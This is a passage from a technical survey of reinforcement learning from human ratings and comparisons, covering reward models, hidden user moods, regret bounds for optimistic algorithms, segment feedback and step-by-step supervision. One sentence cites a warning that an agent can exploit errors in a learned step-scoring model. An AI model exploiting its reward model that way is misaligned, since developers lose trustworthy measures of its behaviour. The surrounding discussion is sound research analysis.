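Workers who made comparisons were faster and made fewer errors in every task than those who gave scores, which suggests that a comparison is not just the difference between two private scores. But a choice carries less information than a number. When Shah and colleagues estimated the true quantities from five workers at a time, the squared error for city distances was 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling mistakes, where the error rates were closer, scores did slightly better, at 0.350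 against 0.358. Because these tasks have right answers, the results are better evidence about the noise in each format than about moods.

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and separate pairwise choices for the same language model answers. In 500 comparisons by people, the order implied by the ratings matched the choice only 40.6% of the time. In another 45% there was a tie in one format but not the other, and in only 14% did the two formats give opposite orders. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a one-sided tie as half an agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the choices agree 63% of the time, so changing the format seems to add little to the disagreement that already exists between people.

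The format had a larger effect on evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. They measured how often the selected answers beat those of a reference model. When human judges made pairwise choices, selection improved the win rate by 5.3 points with the rating-trained model and 11.2 points with the comparison-trained one. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points, respectively. A developer could therefore reach different conclusions about which training method is better, depending on whether the judges compare answers or rate them.

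Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between the formats. In their data, the difference between two helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale had a correlation of 0.90 with preference strength. We should expect a higher figure here because their annotators had just rated both responses when they chose, and the analysis averaged the three most similar annotations for each task. Even so, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner, so the comparisons picked up differences the scale was too coarse to record.

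They also trained reward models on the two kinds of labels for the same responses and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must score the better of two responses higher. With good data, the choice of format made little difference. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Models trained on comparisons scored 91.5 using only the direction of preference and 92.7 using its strength as well. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7.

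Simulations are less informative about hidden states. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across environments. But a program generated all the feedback from known step rewards, with random noise in some tests, so there was no rater's mood to cancel out or carry over. The program also left out pairs with nearly equal returns, where a comparison can be most informative.

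*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that, in a study with eight participants, people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, whereas a simulated rater would give similar ones. A changing internal state could cause this, but so could differences in personal standards. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

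### Strength of preference

Comparisons measure the size of a difference only through how often people choose each side. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that this frequency can be a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no frequency.

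Comparisons without noise reveal only the order of preference, which is provably not enough to choose between language models. Suppose model 1 gives the better response to one prompt and model 2 to another. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must select the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them. If choices are noisy in exactly the way that Bradley–Terry assumes, repeated comparisons also reveal the strength of preference.

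One remedy is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other. The answer is a number, but the person is still comparing two responses, so a constant mood that affects both should still cancel out. The resulting dataset contains more than 25,000 such judgements, and labellers reported taking 6–10% longer than for a plain choice.

In one experiment, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Across 401 cases, an algorithm that used the labellers' stated payments favoured their preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for one that used only their choices. The gain was smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model on the real data, with the two methods favouring the preferred response 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each case by the stated payment widened the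 gap to 56.7% against 52.8%.

### Using ratings and comparisons together

Fageot and colleagues simulated a task where combining ratings and comparisons helps a great deal. A program had to score 100 items, with accuracy on the best items counting most, and one comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings. The program first used ratings to find promising items, then spent the rest of its budget mostly on comparing those. At the largest budget, the weighted correlation between the program's scores and the true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well. In a simpler simulation, where all items counted equally and the program chose pairs at random, mixing the formats had no advantage.

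Shifting moods are another reason to collect both ratings and comparisons. If a person's approval rates fall one afternoon but their choices between the same answers stay the same, their threshold for approval has probably changed, rather than the quality of the answers. The model of Fageot and colleagues has one fixed threshold, so it would need a separate threshold for each session to represent this shift.

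## How can an agent learn from ratings when the state is never observed?

An agent can learn from ratings without working out what the person feels. It has to predict the reward each history earns and then plan with that prediction. In early work of this kind, the only feedback was a single yes or no at the end of each episode.

### One verdict per episode

Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a robot that folds clothes. It is hard to score each arm movement, but easy to see whether the clothes end up folded. As described earlier, the probability of a yes in their model is σ(θ·φ(τ)), and the agent has to learn the d weights in θ.

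Before each episode, the agent fits the weights to the past verdicts by logistic regression. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each situation followed each situation-action pair. It then adds a bonus to the predicted approval of every trajectory, larger where it has less data, and runs the policy with the highest total. This approach, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, encourages the agent to try options it has little data on, and the bonuses shrink as data accumulate.

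The bonus for uncertain weights is proportional to the size of φ(τ), measured so that well-explored directions count for less. Suppose there are two features, all 600 past trajectories had features (1, 0), and a constant κ, explained below, is 25. Then φ(τ) has size 1/√(25 + 600) = 0.04 for another trajectory with features (1, 0), and size 1/√25 = 0.2 for one with features (0, 1), so the bonus for the second is five times as large.

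Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the main part of the regret after T episodes is at most

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] × √T

S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and B limits the size of the weights. κ is the largest factor by which inverting the logistic link can magnify errors. It is about 22 for B = 3, 405 for B = 6 and 22,000 for B = 10. In an ordinary MDP with a reward after every step, the best achievable regret is about √(HSAT). The single verdict makes the regret bound larger, but regret grows with √T in both cases, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

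*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti et al., 2025) extends the approach to a score from 0 to K − 1, with a separate list of weights for each score. The agent is given the transition probabilities, and its regret again grows roughly with √T.

Both methods work only if the developer can choose the features in advance. For example, if a user judges an answer by its worst and last steps, the developer has to know this. When the developer doesn't know how a user's mood works, most of the difficulty is in choosing the features.

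### Learning the reward without identifying the state

Kausik and colleagues replace the known features with a set of candidate decoders and a set of candidate reward functions, both supplied by the developer. If the decoder is deterministic, each pairing of a decoder with a reward function gives a candidate for f, the composite function from histories to rewards. The agent searches the class F of all these candidates for one that fits the ratings. Different pairings can give the same f, and the agent doesn't have to choose between them. For example, confusing steps might frustrate readers in one pairing and reduce their trust in another, with the same effect on the reward.

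The agent learns the transition probabilities separately, from single steps, which gives it an advantage over history-summarisation. With 10 situations, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 40⁵, or about 100 million, complete histories. An agent that treats each history as a separate situation sees at most 1,000 of them in 1,000 episodes. The same episodes contain 4,000 transitions between situations, and there are only 40 pairs of situation and action, so an agent that learns from single steps observes each pair 100 times if it visits the pairs evenly.

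This saving doesn't extend to the reward, because f still takes the whole history as its input. If F allows a different reward for every complete history, there are again about 100 million numbers to learn. If the score is a sum of step rewards, there are 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 numbers. Modelling a user with two moods takes up to 400 step rewards, 200 for each mood, and a rule for switching between them. The developer's assumptions about people therefore determine whether learning the reward is feasible.

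### One episode of POR-UCRL

The first algorithm of Kausik and colleagues, POR-UCRL, adapts UCRL, an optimistic method for ordinary MDPs. A small invented example shows how it works.

Suppose an assistant writes answers in two steps. It can open with a plain step, worth 1 point, or with a technical shortcut, worth 1.3 because it saves the user time. The second step is always clear, and after a plain opening it is worth 1. After a shortcut it is worth c, which is 1 if the shortcut does no harm, 0.5 if it frustrates the user, and 0 if it leaves the user unable to follow. The true value of c is 0.5, so the plain opening is better, with a total of 2 points against 1.8. The assistant knows everything except c. It has used the shortcut 80 times, and 52 users gave the second step a thumbs up.

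The agent first fits f by least squares. It looks for the function in F that minimises

Σ_i (σ(f(τ_i)) − o_i)²

where o_i is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. The formula compares the feedback with σ(f) because approval measures the reward only through the link function, which the agent has to know. The candidates c = 0, 0.5 and 1 predict approval rates of 50%, 62% and 73%. The observed rate is 65%, so the best fit is 0.5.

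Next, the agent builds a confidence set, which contains every candidate whose predictions for the past trajectories are close to those of the best fit, f̂:

Σ_i (σ(f(τ_i)) − σ(f̂(τ_i)))² ≤ β

The threshold β depends on the size of F, the noise in the feedback and the acceptable probability of error. Suppose β is 1. For c = 0 the sum is 80 × 0.1225² = 1.20, which exceeds β, so the agent rules this candidate out. For c = 1 it is 80 × 0.1086² = 0.94, so this candidate stays.

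The agent also keeps a confidence set for the transitions. For each situation and action, the set contains all probability distributions close to the observed frequencies. The permitted distance shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits. In the example, the assistant already knows what follows each step, so the set contains a single model.

Finally, the agent finds the policy with the highest value that any combination of the remaining reward functions and transition probabilities allows. Because c = 1 is still possible, the shortcut could be worth 2.3, while the plain opening is worth 2. The agent therefore uses the shortcut, collects another click and repeats the process.

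If the best fit stays at 0.5, the agent rules out c = 1 after the 85th rating. The shortcut can then be worth at most 1.8, and the agent switches to opening plainly. Each of the 85 shortcuts lost 0.2 points, so the total regret is 17.

An agent that always acted on its best fit could do much worse. Suppose the true c were 1 but a few unlucky early ratings made 0 look most likely. The agent would stop using the shortcut, collect no more evidence about it, and lose 0.3 points in every later episode.

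### Bonuses in place of sets

The second algorithm, POR-UCBVI, uses the same least-squares fit and builds a similar confidence set for f. But it plans with only one model, made up of the best estimates of f and the transition probabilities. It adds a bonus to each trajectory, equal to the largest disagreement between two plausible reward functions:

b(τ) = Σ_h max [f_h(τ[h]) − f′_h(τ[h])], over all f and f′ in the confidence set

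The sum is over the feedback steps. A policy's bonus is the average of b over the trajectories it would produce, plus a separate bonus for uncertain transitions.

In the example, c = 0.5 and c = 1 remain plausible after 80 ratings, so the shortcut's bonus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding this to its estimated value of 1.8 gives a boosted value of 2.3, the same as with POR-UCRL. While c = 0 was still plausible, the bonus was 1, which with the same estimate gives a boosted value of 2.8, although no candidate makes the shortcut worth more than 2.3. Bonuses can therefore cause more exploration than confidence sets, but the agent doesn't have to search over models.

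For the regret bound, the bonus has to be large enough for every policy at once. This is difficult because policies can use the history, so even with 10 situations, 4 actions and 5 steps, the number of policies is 4 raised to a power in the millions. Kausik and colleagues instead show that the reward bonus is large enough for every trajectory, which makes it large enough for every policy because a policy's bonus is an average over trajectories. There are still about 100 million trajectories, but only the logarithm of that number, about 18, appears in the bound.

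### Measuring the difficulty of a class

The regret bounds use two measures of how hard it is to learn a function in F. One is the covering dimension d_C, which is the logarithm of the covering number. The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in F to a given accuracy. For example, with one feature between −1 and 1 and one unknown weight in the same range, a grid of 100 weights is enough to bring every function within 0.01 of one on the grid. With d weights, the covering number grows roughly as 100^d, so d_C is about 4.6d. Kausik and colleagues set the accuracy to 1/T, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

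The other measure is the eluder dimension, d_E, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of histories in which, for each history, some two functions in the class agree closely on all the earlier histories but differ on that one.

For a linear function of d features, the exact values at d suitably chosen histories determine all the weights, so the value at any later history cannot be a surprise. If errors up to a small ε count as agreement, the sequence of surprising histories can be somewhat longer. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) gives its length as about d × ln(B/ε).

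At the other extreme, suppose that at most one of n histories earns a reward. Finding no reward at one history reveals almost nothing about the others, so the agent may have to try them all, and the eluder dimension is n. Russo and Van Roy give an example where the eluder dimension is n but the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many examples are needed to learn from a fixed sample, is only 1. A predictor can overlook one rare history and still be right nearly all the time, but an agent looking for high rewards needs to find that history and may try all the others first.

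### The regret bound and why optimism gives it

For POR-UCRL, Kausik and colleagues prove that with high probability

Regret(T) = Õ((pS√(HA) + Σ_h √(d_E,h × d_C,h)) × √T)

The sum is over the p feedback steps, each with its own d_E and d_C. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The regret term for learning the transitions is pS√(HA). With 10 situations, 4 actions, 5 steps and one rating, it is 10 × √20, or about 45. History-summarisation would replace S with about 100 million, which would raise the term to over 400 million. These figures don't predict the actual regret, since the formula omits constants, but comparing them shows how much the agent gains by learning transitions from single steps.

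The sum accounts for the loss from having to learn the reward. If f is linear in d features and there is one rating, the sum is about d. Because of the factor √T, the average loss per episode falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The proof begins with the fact that the true model is very likely to be in the confidence sets. If so, the optimistic value, meaning the highest value of any policy under any remaining model, is at least the true value of the best policy. This gives

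regret in one episode ≤ optimistic value of the chosen policy − its true value

In the example after 80 ratings, the regret is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5. The best policy, which the agent doesn't know, no longer appears on the right. Any gap between the two terms there comes from an error about trajectories that the agent is about to try. The regret is small whenever this gap is small, and the new data will help to correct the error when the gap is large.

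The gap comes from errors in the transition probabilities and errors in f. The first kind shrink as the agent takes each action in each situation more often. The eluder dimension limits how many times f can be badly wrong about a new history. An error that shrinks as 1/√n adds up to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T, or about 2√T, which gives the square root in the bound.

The bound for POR-UCBVI is similar:

Regret(T) = Õ((p(H√(SA) + S√(HA)) + Σ_h √(d_E,h × (d_C,h + H))) × √T)

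The extra H beside d_C is the price of making the bonus large enough for every trajectory.

Regret is the natural measure when real users receive every answer, for example when a developer regularly updates a deployed assistant using its ratings. If a reward model stands in for the users during training, only the quality of the final policy matters. Kausik and colleagues therefore also bound the sample complexity, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best. For POR-UCRL it is

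Õ(p²HS²A/ε² + p²d_E d_C/ε²)

where d_E and d_C are now the largest values over the feedback steps. This follows from the regret bound. If the agent picks one of its T past policies at random, the expected shortfall is Regret(T)/T, and setting this to ε gives the number of episodes. Any single policy picked this way can be worse than the average.

Kausik and colleagues compare their bound with the one for P-OMLE, an earlier method that learns from comparisons. With one rating per episode, the transition part of their bound is smaller by a factor of H and the reward part by a factor of H². Since the two methods use different feedback, the smaller bound doesn't show that their algorithm is better.

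They also state that both of their algorithms improve on the regret bound of Chatterji and colleagues. With linear features, the reward term in their bound grows as d, while the older bound contains √(κd) × d³. But the detailed version of the new bound multiplies d by κ, while the older one contains only √κ. Ignoring logarithms and other constants, the new bound is about 220 and the old one 15,000 when d = 10 and B = 3. When d = 2 and B = 6, the new bound is about 810 and the old one 650. The new bound is much better when there are many features, but can be worse when there are few and ratings saturate. The objectives also differ, because Chatterji and colleagues maximise the probability of a yes rather than the reward behind it.

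For a language model writing an answer, the advantage in learning transitions largely disappears. If the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, the agent already knows the next situation, which is the old text plus that token. Kausik and colleagues give a version of the bound for known transitions, which drops the term for learning transitions but keeps the term for learning f. The hard part is then choosing a class F that is small enough to learn from but still contains a good description of readers.

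### Limits of the guarantees

The bounds assume that the true reward function and transition probabilities belong to the classes the developer chose. Suppose frustration lasts for one step under every candidate in F, but real users stay frustrated until the end. With more data, the agent will settle on the candidate that fits best, which is still wrong. The developer can't detect this from the confidence set, because it always contains the best-fitting candidate, however bad the fit. A larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but usually has larger d_E and d_C.

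This analysis works poorly for neural networks, which developers normally use as reward models. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A different algorithm can do better for that class, so the eluder dimension can overstate the difficulty. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that several works have found guarantees based on it too loose. Learning with a neural reward model may therefore still succeed when the bound is huge, but the bound gives the developer no useful assurance that it will.

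The short form of the bound also leaves out B and, for a logistic link, κ, which grows exponentially with B because the link saturates. Better algorithms cannot fully remove this effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) proves a lower bound with an unavoidable exponential factor when an agent has to infer rewards from yes/no feedback.

More rating levels give more information, but Elahi and colleagues' guarantee still contains a factor exponential in B. Their experiments replace the theoretical confidence width with a simpler one proportional to 1/√n, so the simulations show that an agent can learn this way but don't test the exact algorithm analysed in the proof.

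Computation is also an obstacle, because both POR-UCRL and POR-UCBVI have to find the best policy among all those that can use the full history, and Kausik and colleagues give no efficient general procedure for this. Planning can be easy for a single candidate model. If there are 10 situations and the user has two moods, and the next mood depends only on the current mood, situation and action, the agent can plan in an ordinary MDP with 20 combinations of situation and mood. But POR-UCRL has to compare many candidate models at once, and the reward bonus in POR-UCBVI may depend on the whole history even when each candidate needs only two moods.

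Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty and offer an efficient variant under two further conditions. The features must be a sum of separate contributions from each step, and the agent must be able to explore every direction of the feature space. The variant runs an exploratory policy in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3), and its regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a million episodes, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors. The first condition also excludes users like the frustrated one in the running example, who motivated the hidden state, because a confusing step could no longer affect the credit for later ones.

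Elahi and colleagues make planning practical by searching only for policies that ignore the history. They note that the best policy may need memory, but that searching over policies with memory often becomes intractable in long episodes. But in the earlier conversation where a user asks for brevity, a memoryless assistant can earn at most three quarters of the achievable reward, however accurately it has learned what the user wants.

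When an agent gets only one rating per episode, it also has to work out which steps led to that rating. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for this that works with general classes of functions and doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It also shows that analysis methods that rely on well-behaved rewards can fail badly when the agent sees only the final outcome.

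Kausik and colleagues report no experiments with POR-UCRL or POR-UCBVI. They describe their work as mainly theoretical and say that optimistic algorithms have inspired practical ones before. One of their examples is posterior sampling (PSRL), in which the agent draws one plausible model at random in each episode and follows the best policy for it. Another is bootstrapped DQN, which trains several neural networks to estimate the value of actions and follows one at a time.

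Drawing one model would remove the search over all the plausible ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* uses this idea to build efficient algorithms for yes/no feedback, but it assumes Markovian rewards. With a hidden mood, the agent would still have to find a good policy for the model it drew. This is manageable if the model has a few moods with simple rules, but it may not be if the reward can depend on the history in any way. A practical version would therefore need a compact description of the person's state, even though the regret bounds don't require one. When feedback arrives during the episode, GOLF, a method that learns the value of actions directly, can sometimes exploit such a description.

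## When does feedback during an episode help?

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show how much feedback during an episode can help. The lock has H digits with A options each, and the agent dials one digit per step. A digit can click only if it and all the digits before it are right, so after one mistake there are no more clicks in that episode. The internal state is the sequence dialled so far.

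Suppose the lock has 5 digits with 4 options each. If only the last digit can click, the agent may have to try all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If every correct digit clicks reliably, the agent can find the digits one at a time, in at most 4 × 5 = 20 single-digit trials. Each digit has three wrong options, so at most 15 episodes contain a mistake.

Clicks may also be faint, so in the model a right digit clicks with probability q. If q is 0.5, a right digit stays silent five times in a row only 3% of the time, so five silent tries are a fairly good reason to move on. Trying every option five times takes 100 trials, still about a tenth of 1,024.

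Kausik and colleagues see the lock as a simplified version of tasks such as finding a way through a maze or writing a proof with feedback on its correctness. A reader who approves each line of a proof only if the whole argument so far is correct gives the same kind of feedback as the lock.

### Why the earlier guarantee misses the shortcut

POR-UCRL, the optimistic method from the previous section, fits a separate reward function for each step. At step 5 there are 1,024 candidate functions, one for each combination. A click at step 1 may show that the combination starts with 3, but the method still keeps every step-5 candidate for combinations that start with 1, because it doesn't link the candidates at different steps. The eluder dimension at step 5 is therefore at least 1,024. With H digits it is at least A^H, so the regret bound grows exponentially with the length of the combination. POR-UCBVI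 has the same weakness.

The proof by Kausik and colleagues shows only that the bound for these methods is exponentially large, not that the methods are exponentially worse than the ideal solution, as they conclude. On this lock, POR-UCRL would do far better than its bound. Suppose clicks are reliable and worth 1 point each. After one silent try with 1 as the first digit, a combination that starts with 1 can be worth at most 4 points, while the true combination can still be worth 5. The optimistic agent therefore never starts with 1 again. It rules out wrong options for the later digits in the same way, so it also makes at most 15 mistakes. In other problems, early rewards may not guide the agent as well, so a guarantee that accounts for the link between steps is still useful.

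### How GOLF links the steps

GOLF (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) learns a Q-function without estimating rewards and transition probabilities separately, which makes it model-free. Q_h(τ, a) is the average total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a after history τ and then acts as well as possible. With reliable clicks, the true Q-function of the lock is 5 for the right first digit, 4 for the right second digit after it, and so on, and 0 after any mistake.

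The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, Q_h = T_h Q_{h+1}, where

T_h Q_{h+1} = average of (reward at step h + highest value of Q_{h+1} at the next step)

The Bellman error of a candidate Q-function is the difference Q_h − T_h Q_{h+1}. Suppose the combination starts with 3, but the candidate is for a combination that starts with 1. It gives the digit 1 a value of 5 and the best digit after it a value of 4, which implies a reward of 1 for a click now. Entering 1 produces no click, so the reward is 0 and the Bellman error is 5 − (0 + 4) = 1.

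GOLF keeps every candidate Q-function whose squared Bellman error on past data is close to the smallest achievable, then acts on the one that predicts the highest total reward. Kausik and colleagues run it with history summarisation, and the regret bound depends on how hard the class of Q-functions is to learn rather than on the number of histories.

The usual measure of that difficulty is the Bellman-eluder dimension. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy can reveal a Bellman error that the earlier ones did not. Each wrong combination has an error at step 5 that appears only when the agent dials that combination, so the dimension is at least A^H − 2, or 1,022 here. The usual analysis of GOLF therefore does not account for the shortcut either.

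Kausik and colleagues change the analysis so that it considers errors at step h only for candidates that are already accurate at the earlier steps. Let 𝒬 be the class of candidates, and let μ_l(Q) be the distribution of histories and actions at step l when the agent follows Q. For a tolerance α, the accurate candidates are

𝒬(α, h) = {Q in 𝒬 : |average of Q_l − T_l Q_{l+1} under μ_l(Q)| ≤ α for every l from 1 to h}

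The history-aware Bellman-eluder dimension is then

d_HABE = max over h of dim_DE(Φ_h, D_h, ε)

Φ_h contains the step-h Bellman errors of the candidates in 𝒬(α, h−1), and D_h contains the candidates' distributions μ_h(Q). The distributional eluder dimension, dim_DE, replaces the single histories in the ordinary eluder dimension with distributions over histories. Errors smaller than ε count as zero.

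In the lock, a candidate's average Bellman error at a step is 0 if its digits up to that step are right and q otherwise. If α is less than q, only candidates whose first h − 1 digits are right remain at step h. That leaves A options for the next digit, so the dimension is A, or 4 in the example. The regret bound for GOLF is

Regret(T) = Õ(pH√(d_HABE × d_C × T))

where d_C is now the covering dimension of the Q-functions. Replacing 1,022 with 4 makes the bound about 16 times smaller. With ten digits, it becomes about 512 times smaller. The full bound also has a term that hardly grows with T but is proportional to 1/α². Since α must be below q, this term is about 25 times larger when right digits click 10% of the time than when they click 50% of the time.

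This advantage disappears if the only click comes at the end. The reward at steps 1 to 4 is then zero for every combination, so every candidate satisfies the Bellman equation at those steps and the agent can't rule any out early. The dimension is again at least A^H − 2, and no algorithm can avoid exponential regret. Kausik and colleagues give a lower bound of order √(A^H × T), the standard result for choosing among A^H unrelated options with noisy rewards. If wrong combinations never click, regret stops growing once the agent finds the right one. But even if the right one always clicks, the agent will have tried about half of the combinations on average by then, which is 512 with five digits and more than 500,000 with ten.

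The choice of candidates also matters. There are 1,024 candidates if each represents one combination at all five steps, but 4¹⁵, or over a billion, if each step can have its own combination, and most of those are inconsistent across steps. Kausik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a single neural network for the Q-function at all steps. They say this is important for the exponential improvement, but they don't test it.

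They recommend such model-free methods when the internal state depends on its own previous value, as in the lock. Otherwise, they expect a model-based method to be good enough.

In the model, rewards arise only at steps with feedback, so asking for feedback more often can also change the agent's goal. If the reader gives a rating after every step, the agent maximises their total satisfaction across all steps, whereas with a single rating at the end, it maximises their satisfaction at that point. In the lock, the same combination is best for both goals, but a difficult explanation may frustrate a reader for most of its length and still leave them satisfied at the end.

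### Rating an episode in segments

People can't always judge every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* divides an episode into m segments of equal length, with feedback at the end of each. Rewards are Markovian and lie between −r_max and r_max. There is no hidden state, so the results isolate the effect of feedback frequency. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to large state spaces, with rewards that are linear in d known features.

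With yes/no feedback, the probability of a yes is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. The regret then contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / (2m))

The factor comes from saturation, which is worse for long segments because their totals can be larger. Both papers prove lower bounds with essentially the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

If H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148 for one segment and e¹ ≈ 2.7 for five. But the lower bound of Liu and colleagues also contains √m, because a yes-or-no answer is about as noisy for a short segment as for a long one, while the difference between good and bad behaviour is smaller. Five segments require five answers per episode, so the table shows both the regret for a fixed number of episodes and the average loss per episode for a fixed number of answers. Only differences within a column are meaningful.

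| Segments (m) | Exponential factor | Regret, same number of episodes (factor × √m) | Loss per episode, same number of answers (factor × m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 25.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions of the episode. After that, more segments can do harm, especially if each answer costs money. The formula omits constants and describes the hardest problems, so the number of segments that minimizes it is not a recommendation.

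The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* fit this pattern. With episodes of 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, regret under yes/no feedback fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. The theoretical factor with these settings drops from about 72 billion with one segment to 3.5 with twenty.

The number of segments, m, hardly matters if the feedback is a noisy sum of the rewards in each segment. The upper and lower bounds of Liu and colleagues are then both about d√(HT), and m appears only in a logarithm. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor had already shown that an agent can learn from one such sum per episode. The agent in effect solves simultaneous equations. For example, if the rewards for steps x, x and y add up to 5 and those for x, y and y add up to 4, then x is worth 2 and y is worth 1.

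Dividing an episode into shorter segments gives the agent more equations, but each covers fewer steps. This gains little, because the agent only has to predict the total for the episode. If each of 20 steps adds noise with variance 1, the episode total has variance 20. With five equal segments, each segment total has variance 4, and these variances also add up to 20.

A person who scores segments out of ten, however, probably makes an error of similar size whether the segment is long or short. Adding five such scores would give five times the error variance of a single score for the whole episode, so scoring more often could make the estimate of the total less accurate.

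Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to divide each episode after seeing the trajectory, and find that their bound for yes/no feedback is smallest when the segments are equal. The bound contains the sum of 1/slope over the segments, with each slope measured at the segment's largest possible reward. For 20 steps with r_max = 0.5, two segments of 10 steps give about 300, while segments of 15 and 5 steps give about 1,820 because feedback on the longer segment saturates much more. This worst-case calculation does not account for the possibility that people judge natural units, such as a paragraph or a parking manoeuvre, more reliably than arbitrary ones.

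Segment ratings can be more useful when there is a hidden state. For the frustrated user in the running example, answer A, which starts with the confusing step, is worth 0.5, and answer B, which ends with it, is worth 2. The halves of A are worth −0.5 and 1, and those of B are worth 2 and 0. Two clear steps are therefore worth 2 at the start of B but only 1 at the end of A, which suggests that something carried over from the first half of A. From the totals alone, a developer could conclude instead that only the confusing step is worth less at the start, but the ratings of each half rule this out.

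### Step-by-step supervision of reasoning

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision judges only the result. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people check every step of a model's solutions to maths problems and trained a verifier to predict their judgements. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this approach improved performance by about 8% compared with training on final answers.

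*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, attributes such gains to feedback on a step showing more precisely what went wrong. It also notes that step labels are expensive, and hard to define when the correctness of a step is ambiguous. This ambiguity is a serious problem for explanations, where a correct step may still confuse the reader. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses a cheaper option, labelling only one step in every k. Unlike a segment rating, such a label doesn't directly cover the steps in between.

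Developers usually train a model to score the steps because people can't check every new answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this model can be biased or badly calibrated, and that an agent can exploit its errors. A reliable program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit, but it doesn't show which steps were useful.

Outcome supervision can sometimes teach a model about the steps as well. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes an earlier finding that reward models trained only on final outcomes can learn to approximate step-by-step feedback. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this depends on how uncertain the outcome remains once we know which steps are correct. If little uncertainty remains, a model has to pick up information about the steps to predict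 the outcome well, but it may not if a lot remains. A reader's mood adds to this uncertainty, so a satisfaction rating probably teaches a model less about the steps than a correct or incorrect final answer does.

### Is feedback on every step necessary?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision can be nearly as informative as process supervision. They consider a developer who has n past trajectories and knows only the total reward of each. The developer chooses the step rewards, from a class R of candidates, that best reproduce the totals. The error in the predicted value of a new policy is then at most about

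H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n)

For each situation and action, compare how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action with how often the old policy does. C is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. Standard methods that use a reward for every step also need more data as C grows, so having only the totals multiplies the data needed by at most some extra factors of H.

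This is surprising because errors can cancel in a total. A model might overestimate the score for the opening of an answer by 5 points and underestimate the score for its ending by 5. But if the data contain every combination of two openings and two endings, a model that gets all four totals right must overestimate both openings by the same amount and underestimate both endings by that amount. It then also predicts the right total for any policy that chooses among them. The proof extends this idea to many steps and relies on the Markov property.

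The result is much weaker when the situation includes the history. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new one always chooses the first. If the situation is only the step number, C is 2. If it is the whole history, C is 2²⁰, or about a million, because the old policy rarely produced that exact sequence. Jia and colleagues point out that this happens with language models when the situation is the text so far. The same problem arises when an agent uses histories to account for a hidden state.

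*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that have to collect their own data, and contains two results that seem to conflict. The first depends on coverability, the smallest C that a single distribution of data could achieve for all policies at once. If coverability is low, learning from outcomes takes only about H times as many episodes as GOLF needs with a reward for every step. The second result is a family of two-step problems with d-dimensional rewards, where the number of episodes needed grows roughly as d² with feedback on both steps, but exponentially with d when the agent sees only the total reward.

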